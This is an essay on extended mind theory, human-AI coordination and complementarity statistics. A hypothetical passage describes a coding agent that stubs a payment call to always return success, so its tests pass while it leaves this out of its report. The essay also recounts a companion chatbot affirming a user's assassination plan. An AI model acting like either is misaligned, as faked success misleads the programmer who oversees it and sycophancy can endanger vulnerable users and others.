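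Smart, Clowes and Clark ask instead whether a language model with an outside store of texts is itself an extended system. Smart, the lead author, concludes that their model is not, because the app starts the search and the model only receives the results, whereas Otto opens his notebook himself. The three did not all agree on how much this difference matters. If Smart is right, the case for an extended system is stronger for a person who asks a chatbot a question than for their model, because the process starts with the person's question and ends with the person's action.

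They also consider a version of Inga who uses a notebook although she could have remembered the address. They see no reason to treat her differently from Otto, just as doing sums on paper counts as extended thinking even when someone could have done them in their head. An AI could therefore be part of the mind of a person who doesn't depend on it.

*AI Extenders*, by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, leaves out acceptance and so avoids the difficulty it raises. It requires the outside resource to be constant in a person's life, highly accessible and reliable. It defines a cognitive extender as an outside element, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person and enables or improves their thinking, and whose removal takes away all of the benefit or more. In the running example, this definition covers both a doctor who drops from 80% to the original 70% when the AI is down and one who drops to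 62%. The first has lost all of the benefit. The second has lost more, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold call atrophy, and is the only one of the two who is dependent.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation to show what an extender is. A person who sends off a whole novel for machine translation has outsourced the job. A person who studies the result and picks up elegant turns of phrase has learned something and can do without the machine next time. The machine is an extender when someone who knows a little of both languages works with it sentence by sentence, learns where it fails and corrects what makes no sense. They expect the person and machine together to translate much better than either could alone, though they did not test this. They also insist that an extender must lack autonomy, since a person working with an autonomous system is collaborating with it. A coding assistant that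 completes a programmer's line can therefore be an extender, but an agent that works alone for three hours can't.

Their account is the most useful of these for describing careful work with an AI, but it gives up part of the original claim. Clark and Chalmers made separate arguments about thinking and beliefs. The translator's thinking can run partly through the machine even though she distrusts half of what it suggests, so automatic acceptance is needed only for beliefs. If Otto checked every address in his notebook on a map before setting out, the entries would be suggestions that he came to believe only after checking.

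Other philosophers reject a sharp boundary. Osler, following Richard Heersmink, treats integration as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how much information flows between person and aid, how long they have been coupled, how far the person trusts the aid, how personalised it is and how much it changes the person's thinking. Otto's notebook scores high on most of these, while a metro map that a tourist uses for three days scores low. A chatbot with two years of someone's conversations in its memory may be highly personalised but only moderately trusted. The dimensions describe such mixed cases better than a yes-or-no answer does. But there is no rule for combining them, and more trust means more integration even when the trust is misplaced.

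Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose "midtended" cognition as a separate category for work with generative AI. It falls between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend into outside things. For example, a writer might accept the second half of a sentence from an AI and find that it matches, or nearly matches, what they meant. It may then be impossible to say who intended what.

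### System 0

Otto decides to open his notebook, but much of what AI does for people happens before they decide anything. Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024), in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, call this "system 0". The name builds on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (system 1) and slow, analytical thinking (system 2). System 0 is an artificial layer that processes information before the other two and so shapes what they work with. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) counts search engines, recommendation systems and language models as part of system 0, and contrasts them with a calculator, which people pick up and put down.

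Suppose 400 people apply for a job and an AI ranks them. The hiring manager reads the top ten applications carefully, checks the references and rejects the candidate the AI ranked first. She has avoided over-reliance in the sense that she accepted nothing without scrutiny. But the best candidate may have been ranked 57th, and however carefully she read the top ten, she would never have considered that application.

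System 0 accounts for the effect of selecting information before a person receives it. The conditions taken from Otto's notebook miss this effect because they all concern what a person does with information once they have it. In *Before You Think*, Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) prefer System 0 to Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory, in which AI is a third system that supplements or replaces a person's own intuition and deliberation. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) go further and argue that conventional oversight can't reach this early stage, so safety has to come from a design in which the person and the AI constrain each other.

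The examples don't fully justify the name. Systems 1 and 2 are ways one person thinks, but a ranking program works outside the person, so calling it another system of the same mind assumes that the extended mind argument has succeeded. The program meets the conditions less well than the notebook does, because the manager doesn't consult it about the other 390 applicants and may not know how it ranked them. Editors, librarians and secretaries also selected what people saw long before AI. In *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger doubts that people who don't use ChatGPT are fundamentally different from those who do. He adds that people have feared the loss of critical thinking with every kind of progress, and that "it hasn't quite happened".

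A chatbot only partly fits the description, because the user usually thinks of a question first. The user's ideas may also shape the answer, as they seem to have done in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

To test such claims, researchers need to measure the influence. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how well a person's decisions can be predicted from an AI's, and vice versa, over repeated use, or how far a person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. The first measure could mislead, since a good doctor and a good AI will often agree simply because both are right. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving similar managers different shortlists from the same 400 applications and comparing whom they hire.

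### Three hard cases

Suppose the company behind Otto's chatbot replaces the model while he sleeps. If the stored facts survive, he can still find the museum, though he may have to learn new ways of asking. If the company deletes them, he loses what he would have lost if someone had stolen his notebook. The strangest case is one in which the update mistakenly changes 53rd Street to 51st. Clark and Chalmers hold that a second Otto, who had mistakenly written "51st" in his notebook, would believe that the museum was on 51st Street. If only the current entry matters, the first Otto's belief also changed overnight, although he heard and read nothing new, which is hard to accept. Requiring that Otto accepted the information in the past avoids this result, because he never accepted 51st Street. That is a strong reason to keep the requirement for any store that other people can edit.

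Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Hernández-Orallo and Vold conclude that nobody should tamper with an extended mind without permission, or remove part of it because its owner can no longer pay. They want regulators to look especially at what happens when an extender changes or stops working. Most of this is good advice even if the extended mind thesis is false, because Otto would still need notice of the update and a copy of his stored facts if they were just information he can't do without.

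In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail spent weeks telling Sarai, an AI companion made with the app Replika, about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin of the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*. As Osler recounts, the chatbot told him he was "well trained" and that the plan was viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler calls this a distributed delusion, one that the person and the AI sustain between them. An AI can introduce a false belief that the user absorbs, or affirm and elaborate one the user already has. A chatbot can preserve a delusion as a notebook can, but it can also agree with the user. Osler argues that a chatbot is seductive because it both aids thinking and seems like another person who confirms what one thinks.

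The case confirms that close integration can be very bad for someone, but it is weaker evidence that the delusion was partly in the chatbot. A human friend who flattered Chail and encouraged the plan would have influenced his mind without being part of it, and Adams and Aizawa's objection applies just as well to Sarai. Chail also had clinically diagnosed delusions, and a single case can't show what he would have done without the app. Still, Osler's description gives an investigator or psychiatrist a reason to read the whole conversation. Someone who looked only for false statements by the chatbot could miss how it built on Chail's own false statements, which is an extreme example of sycophancy.

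Most of this literature puts a person at the centre of the extended system. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that the human organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" of such a system, then proposes the reverse, in which people extend a machine's processing. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition also allows this, since it doesn't require the beneficiary to be human.

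Suppose an agent has spent two hours writing a report on the state of a bridge. It sends an engineer a photograph and asks whether a dark line is a crack or a stain, and she answers "crack" in five seconds. The agent started the exchange and used the answer, so by Smart's test she is an outside resource for the agent, much as the notebook is for Otto. This doesn't require the agent to have a mind, because Smart and colleagues allow that such a process may be only extended computation. If she also commissioned the report, she and the agent are using each other. But if someone else did, she may never see the report, and will have no way of knowing whether the agent drew the right conclusion from her answer.

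## What a model of joint thinking must specify

The engineer and the agent are in some sense thinking about the bridge together, but we can't infer from this that the report will be right. That depends on details such as whether the agent can tell how closely she looked at the photograph, and whether anyone who knows bridges will read the conclusion. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar point about people who oversee AI systems. Keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee good judgement, so someone has to design how the human and the AI work together.

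A model of joint thinking has to specify at least eleven such details before it can predict anything. Most come from research on how people coordinate with each other and with robots. These details can differ greatly between uses of AI. For example, a doctor might type a patient's symptoms into a chatbot, ask what illness could cause them, and read the reply a few seconds later. A programmer might instead ask an agent at nine in the morning to move a shop's website to a new payment company, and come back at five to find 4,000 changed lines of code and a note that all the tests pass.

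### Where the system ends and whose goal it serves

The boundary of a system determines which people, machines and records count as part of it. Hollnagel and Woods set the boundary according to the purpose of the study, and the choice can change how we judge a machine. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of driverless cars in a race that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held on a course with traffic. Some cars could follow the road but not deal with other vehicles. They were at best semi-autonomous on the full course, but would have counted as fully autonomous on an empty road. Similarly, the coding agent does the whole job if the job ends when the tests pass, but only part of it if the job ends when customers can pay.

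*Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that once a person and an AI are closely coupled, asking which of them had a thought is as arbitrary as asking which part of the brain had it. But a model has to keep the person and the AI distinct even when it treats them as one system, because a hospital choosing between retraining its doctors and replacing its software needs to know where a mistake came from. Someone who only wants to know how well the pair performs may not need the distinction.

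The parts may not share a goal either. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) points out that drivers on a busy road coordinate closely although each only wants to finish their own journey safely. The doctor may want the right diagnosis, while the hospital wants shorter queues and the company behind the chatbot wants the doctor to keep using it. If a model assumes a single shared goal, a chatbot that pleases doctors with wrong answers could look successful.

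### The basic compact

Klein and colleagues extended the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to relay races, traffic and American football. On their account, people act jointly only if they intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does, so two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not acting jointly.

Joint activity depends on what Klein and colleagues call a basic compact, a usually unspoken agreement to do the extra work that coordination takes. Each party agrees to put some of its own short-term goals aside, act predictably, clear up misunderstandings, and tell the others before dropping out.

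Suppose Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, and Alice, who lives near him, lets him follow her car. Alice has to drive more slowly than she would like and avoid complicated shortcuts. If a friend arranged the convoy and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed to it, he may see her turn down several side streets, decide that she is lost, and leave. Alice then circles back to look for him. Or Bob takes a wrong turn, and Alice concludes that he has recognised the area and drives home without him. Either of them may have good reasons to leave the convoy, but leaving without a signal causes trouble because the other keeps acting as if the agreement still held.

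An agent can leave a joint activity in the same way. Suppose it can't connect to the payment company's server, so it writes a stand-in that always returns "payment accepted". The tests pass, but the agent has dropped the most important part of the job. Unless its final note mentions the stand-in, the programmer has no reason to suspect that it did.

Also in 2004, Klein, Woods and three others published ten challenges for anyone who wants to make a machine a good team player. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, later built a design method partly on these challenges. The machine would have to:

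1. enter into a basic compact
2. form adequate models of what the others intend and do
3. be predictable
4. take direction
5. make its own status and intentions obvious
6. interpret the others' signals
7. negotiate goals
8. plan together with the others
9. help direct everyone's attention to what matters
10. help keep the costs of coordination down

The goal of coordinating efficiently conflicts with most of the other challenges, because signals, questions and checks all take time. Klein and colleagues note that a 400-metre relay with 24 runners would lose more time in handovers than it gained from fresh runners. Similarly, an agent that asked the programmer a question every ten minutes would be easy to direct but would leave the programmer little time for other work.

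*Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (McDermott, Walker and colleagues, 2017) summarises 39 papers for people who buy military systems and arrives at a similar list. Its ten themes include common ground, predictability, directing attention and calibrated trust. It has no separate theme for whose goal counts or for what happens when a partner drops out, perhaps because armed forces expect to settle the goal before they order a system. People who open a chatbot at work have usually settled much less beforehand.

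### How partners lose common ground

Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and know they share. According to Klein and colleagues, it comes from what the partners knew beforehand, what has happened since they began, and what they can both see now. In one of their examples, a senior anaesthetist returns in the middle of brain surgery, glances at the monitors and remarks that the patient's heart is beating fast. The junior replies that this is better than slow. From those few words, the senior understands that the heart had slowed and that the treatment had overshot, though most people would need a much longer explanation.

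The breakdown that Klein and colleagues consider fundamental starts when one person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other person doesn't know it, and doesn't know that they are supposed to, so they don't ask. The first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation.

They describe a flight from Dallas to Miami that an airline dispatcher had rerouted around a line of thunderstorms. The next air traffic control centre rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on the old one. The captain agreed, assuming that the controllers had seen the weather, but their information about it was incomplete. The storms trapped the aircraft, which circled until it ran low on fuel and then flew through them to land. The dispatcher, who could have explained the reroute, was busy with about 30 other flights and thought the matter was settled.

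A doctor can lose common ground with a chatbot just as easily. Suppose the doctor knows that the patient has kidney disease but doesn't type it in. The chatbot recommends a drug without asking about kidney problems, and the doctor takes this to mean that the drug is safe for the kidneys.

Partners also need to see enough of each other's state, including how confident each one is and how close each one is to its limits. In a flight simulator, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing. The captain suspected a faulty gauge. A real leak would have made the aircraft harder to fly, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. He was working hard to keep the aircraft level, but he was managing, and he thought the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real.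 Asking a chatbot whether it is sure can fail in much the same way, because the answer may not address what the user wanted to find out.

The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* observes that human performance tends to deteriorate gradually, whereas overloaded automation often breaks down suddenly and without warning. A tired colleague slows down and makes small slips, which gives others time to step in. A chatbot may give no such signal, because its wrong answer may look exactly like the correct one before it.

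A model must specify the order in which the human and the AI share information, because whoever goes first can influence the other, as physicians seem to have influenced the AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues. If the model leaves out this order, an AI that repeats the physician's own diagnosis would count as a second opinion.

Messages can also fail after they are sent. Klein and colleagues borrow Clark's four-rung ladder, in which the recipient has to notice a message, read it, understand it and act on it. A sensible action is good evidence that the recipient read the message, but the sender has little reason to assume that anyone understood a message just because it was sent. Klein once asked a production associate to send a colleague the "presentation" he had given in Scotland, for the colleague to give in Vienna. She sent the slides but not the handouts for an exercise, because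 she didn't think of a text file as a presentation. Klein found out only the day before the colleague was due to leave.

Klein and colleagues doubt that asking people to report back what they understood would generally prevent this, since the associate had no doubts to report. They think explaining the purpose, which was to run the same session in Vienna, would have been better. For the same reason, telling the coding agent that customers must be able to pay throughout the switch may be more useful than listing the files to change.

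But people can only explain a purpose they have worked out. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), which examines how people describe long projects to humans and to AI, quotes a participant who said that people often have no clear picture of what they want at the start. Participants wanted an AI that would contribute from early on, not just a "literal executor" of instructions. With such an AI, the goal may change during the work, so a model must specify who may change it.

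### Why a list of who does what is not enough

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that listing what people and machines each do better, then assigning tasks accordingly, can't produce good coordination, because automation changes the work that remains and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Klein and colleagues compare this to washing the dishes with a five-year-old's help. The adult may have no less to do, but the work changes from washing dishes to watching the child. Researchers have made such lists since the early 1950s, and the lists are partly right, since nobody should multiply long numbers by hand when a computer is available.

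A fixed list also assumes that the work stays the same. In Neuroscience News' *Alignment is the Secret to Human-AI Teamwork*, Bei Yan, who studies teams of people and machines, argues that dividing tasks in advance works only if the tasks are stable and predictable. Her example is a trading algorithm that follows preset rules when an unexpected event upsets the market. A person then has to take over work that the list gave to the machine.

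Another approach is to rate how automated the machine is. In a 1978 study of remotely operated underwater robots, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

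Johnson and colleagues object that a single number for autonomy combines two meanings of the word. A machine may be self-sufficient, meaning it can do the job without help, or self-directed, meaning nobody else controls what it does. A machine that can perform every step but starts each one only on request is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed, and calling it half autonomous would describe neither property.

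The levels may not be in the right order. A machine that offers options ranks below one that chooses among them, but it may already have settled the matter if the person has no other way of learning what the options are. A hiring manager who reads only the ten applications an AI ranked highest is in this position. Sheridan and Verplank also wrote their levels for a single step in a decision, and later researchers applied them to whole jobs. Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took them.

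Still, the level of automation does seem to predict some effects on human performance. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of earlier experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people were less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such predictions hold in complex workplaces, and favour models that also include teamwork and trust. A high level of automation may therefore be a useful warning that a takeover will be difficult, but it doesn't show what the person will need to take over.

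### Who needs whom

Johnson and colleagues developed an alternative, coactive design, which starts from what the partners need from each other. *Coactive Design* defines "dependence" as lacking some knowledge, skill or resource that an activity requires. This differs from lasting dependence on AI, so "need" is a safer word for it. A guide dog can meet a blind person's need for help finding the way, but it creates a new need, because the person has to be able to tell the dog where to go. Adding an AI to a job can create needs in the same way. For example, a programmer who has an AI write the code then needs to find out what it does.

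Some needs are hard, meaning the work can't go ahead unless someone meets them. Others are soft. For example, a colleague who warns "watch your step" or mentions that they are running late is helping someone who could have managed alone. Johnson and colleagues have observed that great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle soft needs, although they give no measurements. A list of tasks leaves out such help because it isn't anyone's task.

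Much of what people want from an AI may be of the soft kind. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), participants set up 54 AI writing partners, 43 for higher-level support and only 11 for local help with the text. They allowed 31 of the 54 to step in when the writer paused, finished a sentence or selected some text. A division of tasks does not settle whether an interruption after every sentence helps or distracts a writer.

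To meet each other's needs, partners require three things:

- Observability: each can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the task.
- Predictability: each acts predictably enough for the other to plan around it.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

The aim is enough of each, since too much information can be as bad as too little. All three apply to both the person and the AI. For example, a doctor has to be able to redirect a chatbot, and the chatbot's warning about a drug has to be able to change what the doctor does.

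Johnson's team used this method in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot with a delay of at least half a second. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot play it back. This failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't detect whether it was holding the hose, and the script gave the operator no chance to check. Playing the script one step at a time let the operator anticipate a problem, but the operator could fix it only by aborting and writing a new script. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

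In the competition's five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts. Only half ran without intervention, and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight. It won the competition by 52 points to 39. The victory is weak evidence for the method, since the teams also differed in their software and operators. The failed script is better evidence, because the robot and the task stayed the same while the operator's ability to see and redirect the robot changed.

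The hose example also shows why a model must specify who or what can notice a mistake, and from what evidence. The original script specified neither. A second check adds little if it is prone to the same errors as the first, as may happen when an agent writes both the code and its tests.

Partners also change over time. Yan argues that people and AI develop shared expectations gradually, as people learn how the AI behaves and adjust their trust in it. A model based on their first week together may not describe their tenth. But the National Academies chapter warns that a machine that adapts may become less predictable. If a chatbot starts giving shorter answers because a doctor seems to prefer them, the doctor may not realise that it now leaves out rare illnesses. *Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues, reviewed 192 articles and found that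 inflexible communication, limited shared understanding and poorly calibrated trust were recurring obstacles. It suggests training people and AI together, but adds that the studies' methods differed so much that clear conclusions are hard to draw.

### Partners that model each other

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI should be a "thought partner" and set three requirements. The AI should understand the user, including the user's goals, limited time and possibly false beliefs. The user should be able to understand the AI. Both should work from a shared and accurate picture of the world. A chatbot with extensive medical knowledge but no information about what the doctor using it already believes would meet only part of the third requirement.

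They recommend using Bayesian inference to understand the user. This method revises the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicts the observations. Suppose a programmer adds 2 and 3 in JavaScript and asks why the result is 23. The program had stored the 3 as text, so JavaScript joined the two digits instead of adding them. Either the programmer didn't notice that the 3 was text, or the programmer noticed but expected JavaScript to convert it to a number. Say the initial probabilities of these hypotheses are 70% and 30%.

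The programmer then adds, "It should have converted it." Perhaps 80% of people with the wrong expectation would write this, but only 5% of those who hadn't noticed the text. The probability that the programmer has the wrong expectation is now (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 87%. A good answer would now explain JavaScript's conversion rules instead of pointing out the text, as it would have before the remark. Collins and colleagues describe a system called WatChat that works similarly. It infers which misconception would have led a programmer to expect a different result, then explains what is wrong with that misconception.

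Collins and colleagues want designers to build models of the user explicitly, because an understanding that emerges only as a by-product of training may be brittle. Language models now pick up a good deal about their users from conversation alone, so the argument from brittleness is weaker than it was in 2024. But people can also inspect and edit an explicit model. A doctor who could read the entry "assumes the patient has healthy kidneys" would correct it in seconds if it were wrong. They also admit that anyone can use a model of a person's beliefs to mislead or manipulate that person.

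Joint thinking requires more than a good AI partner. Collins and colleagues distinguish the partner from the infrastructure around it, such as rules about when people may consult the AI and whether the person or the AI should start. The best order may depend on each one's strengths and on the kind of thinking involved. For example, a doctor might do best to withhold a diagnosis from the AI when checking it, but has to reveal it to understand why it is wrong.

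### A question and a day's work

The table applies all eleven properties to the doctor's question and the programmer's task.

| Property | Asking a chatbot about a diagnosis | Giving an agent a day-long coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The doctor, the chatbot and whatever the doctor types in | The programmer, agent, code and tests, and perhaps the payment company's server and colleagues' unfinished changes |
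| Whose goal counts | The doctor's, which is to explain these symptoms | The programmer's, but the request doesn't mention customers' saved cards |
| Who does what and who needs whom | The chatbot suggests illnesses, and the doctor examines the patient and decides; the doctor could manage alone | The agent plans, writes and tests; it needs passwords and decisions from the programmer |
| Order of information | Question, answer, further question, all within minutes | One request at nine and one result at five |
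| Common ground | The conversation, but not what the doctor left out | The request; by noon the agent has also processed hours of results that the programmer hasn't seen |
| Predictability | The doctor knows roughly what kind of answer will come | The programmer can't foresee which files will change |
| View of the other's state and confidence | The doctor sees a fluent answer; the chatbot has no sign that the doctor is in a hurry | The programmer has a log too long to read; the agent has no sign of which risks worry the programmer |
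| Who can redirect or overrule | The doctor can ask again or ignore the answer | The programmer can stop the agent at any time, but has to know that there is a reason to |
| How errors get caught | The doctor's knowledge, a physical examination and laboratory tests | Automatic tests, some of which the agent wrote, and any review by a colleague |
| Change over time | The doctor learns which questions the chatbot answers well | The agent changes code that the programmer used to know well |
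| When one drops out | The doctor carries on without the chatbot | The agent may abandon part of the job without a clear signal; if the programmer is away, the agent has to wait or guess |

The doctor's case also has gaps, mainly in what the doctor left out and how confident the chatbot's answer should sound. But each exchange is short, so the next message can correct a misunderstanding, and the doctor makes every decision.

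In the programmer's case, the goal, the common ground, the view of the agent's state, the power to redirect it and the rules for dropping out are all unsettled, and each gap makes the others worse. Suppose the agent finds at eleven that it can't transfer customers' saved cards to the new company. The request doesn't cover this, so the agent could ask the programmer, make every customer enter their card again, or keep the old system running alongside the new one. If it asks while the programmer is in meetings until two, it may lose three hours. If it chooses for itself, the programmer can overrule it in principle, but has no reason to do so until five. By then six hours of work depend on the choice, and reversing it may take most of another day.

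The programmer could settle much of this in advance by specifying which decisions the agent must bring back, what it should do if nobody replies, and that its final note must begin with anything it left undone. Checking the work at noon would also limit the damage from the eleven o'clock decision to an hour's work. None of these steps requires a more capable agent. A more capable agent might run into fewer obstacles, but programmers would probably also give it longer tasks, with more decisions that nobody foresaw.

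### Objections to the word "teammate"

Much of this theory describes machines as partners or team players, and this language may do harm. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the teammate metaphor to Licklider and reports 60 years of debate about it. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that "teammate" implies that person and machine are equals. They also warn that when a computer presents itself as more human than it is, users may read intentions into its output that aren't there.

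If a human colleague doesn't mention any problems, a programmer can usually take that as a sign that there are none, because the colleague knows what they agreed to under the basic compact and would be embarrassed to have hidden something. An agent's silence is weaker evidence because the agent has no embarrassment to fear. A programmer who thinks of the agent as a teammate may mistakenly give its silence the same weight as a colleague's.

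The theory can be defended on the grounds that good teammates don't trust each other blindly. A relay runner starts more slowly if the incoming runner looks tired. McDermott and colleagues require a system to show its users when they can rely on it, when they need to watch it more closely, and when its performance is unacceptable. Calling the agent a "tool" can also mislead people. A programmer who thinks of it as a tool may not check whether it misunderstood the job or left half of it undone, because nobody expects a hammer to do either.

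Collins and colleagues would design an AI partner around how people think, but make clear that it is a machine and avoid making it resemble a person. Participants in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* similarly hoped for the reasoning and initiative of a trusted expert without the social effort of dealing with one. One of them liked being able to question an AI more directly, because a person might feel badgered or disbelieved. Users who worry about an AI's feelings may ask fewer of the questions that would expose a mistake, which is a good reason not to make it seem too much like a colleague. A company can call its agent software and still meet every condition of the compact.

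## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

A pair can settle all these details and still do worse than one of its members would alone, so researchers compare it with two baselines. The pair shows *augmentation* if the person does better with the AI than without it, and *complementarity* if the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In the running example, the doctor alone is right 70% of the time, the AI alone 85%, and the doctor with the AI's advice 80%, so the pair shows augmentation but not complementarity.

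A study that reported only augmentation would describe this as a ten-point improvement over doctors working alone. A hospital manager who read it might have doctors review every AI answer, even though reviewing takes time and results in five fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients than using the AI alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can beat their own unaided score just by copying a more accurate AI, which raises the question of why they should be involved at all.

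*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes an index of complementarity that subtracts the better member's score from the pair's score, then divides the result by the better member's score. For the doctor and the AI, the index is (80 − 85) / 85, or about −0.06.

Augmentation is still the right measure where the AI can't act alone. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the hospital only has to decide whether to give the doctor an AI.

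### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent, meaning the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the doctor is right or wrong. Both are then right in 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% of cases and both wrong in 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%. They disagree in the remaining 36%, made up of the 25.5% of cases where only the AI is right and the 10.5% where only the doctor is.

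If the doctor accepts every answer they agree on, the pair's accuracy is 59.5% + 36% × q, where q is the share of disagreements in which the doctor picks the right side. To beat the AI's 85%, q has to be more than 25.5 / 36, or about 71%, which is the share a doctor would get right by always following the AI. The doctor who scores 80% picks the right side in about 57% of disagreements, which is better than choosing at random but worse than always following the AI.

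The doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone only if the doctor is right in more than half of the overrides, because each wrong override cancels the gain from a correct one. The doctor is right in only 29% of all disagreements, and so needs some way to recognise when to override the AI. A doctor who overrode the AI for only eight patients in 100, and was right about five of them, would bring the pair's accuracy to 87%.

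Now suppose the AI is right 97% of the time. Among 1,000 patients, the two would disagree on 312. The AI would be right in 291 of those cases and the doctor in 21, so q has to be more than about 93%. The doctor is as skilled as before and disagrees with the AI almost as often, but is now wrong in nearly all the disagreements.

Errors are often correlated, because some patients are hard for everyone to diagnose. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time again, but it and the doctor are both wrong in 10% of cases instead of 4.5%. They then disagree less often, and the doctor has fewer of the AI's errors to catch:

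| | Disagreements | Doctor right, AI wrong | Share of disagreements the doctor must get right | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 85%, independent errors | 36% | 10.5% | 71% | 95.5% |
| AI 85%, correlated errors | 25% | 5% | 80% | 90% |
| AI 97%, independent errors | 31.2% | 2.1% | 93% | 99.1% |

Correlated errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. When the doctor and the 85%-accurate AI agree, they are right 93% of the time if their errors are independent, but 87% of the time with the correlated errors in the table. If the doctor were wrong about every patient the AI got wrong, choosing between their answers could never beat the AI alone.

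### Combining two confidence judgements

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) developed a formula that settles disagreements between a person and an AI by how sure each one is. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same photographs and gave a probability for every category.

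The model assumes that each judgement comes from hidden scores, one for each category, and that the correct category tends to score highest. A person's choice and confidence rating are rough evidence of these scores, while a program's probabilities are more direct. The model uses photographs whose correct category is known to estimate how accurate the person and the program are, how much evidence each level of confidence provides, and how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated. For a new photograph, it uses both judgements to calculate the probability of each category.

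A simpler calculation shows the principle. Suppose half of the doctor's patients have the disease. The AI says that a certain patient has it, and when it is this confident it is right 90% of the time, so the odds of disease are 9 to 1. The doctor disagrees, and when this confident is right 60% of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 6. If their errors are independent, we can multiply the odds to get 9 × 4/6 = 6, a probability of about 86% that the patient has the disease. But if the doctor is right 95% of the time when this confident, the odds are 9 × 5/95, or about 0.47, and the probability falls to 32%. The doctor is then more likely to be right about this patient, although the AI is more accurate overall. If the doctor and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, multiplying their odds when they agree overstates the evidence, so the full model has to allow for correlation.

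Steyvers and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a program, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. A person and a program could therefore do better together than two people or two programs, even if one was slightly less accurate. On the most distorted photographs, using the confidence of both the person and the program raised the accuracy of these mixed pairs from 67% to 75%. But mixed pairs did better than the other pairs only when the person and the program were about equally accurate. Steyvers and colleagues calculate that the gap in accuracy could be larger, but still limited, if the person's and the program's errors were completely uncorrelated.

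Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a simpler formula on a harder task. Neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 had to pick which of two abstracts for a study had the real results. The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a human judgement improved every combination of models. Without the confidence ratings, adding a human no longer reliably helped on this task, although the same formula worked just as well without the ratings on the distorted photographs. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the best models available because people might have had nothing to add to a far better model.

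Medical diagnosis shows the same pattern. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, which covers more than 2,000 written cases, mixed groups of physicians and language models beat individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. In all three projects, people and machines judged separately and a formula determined the final decision, but most people who use an AI see its answer and then decide for themselves.

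### When the person has the last word

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. The pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The experiments therefore showed augmentation but, on average, no complementarity (which Vaccaro and colleagues call "synergy").

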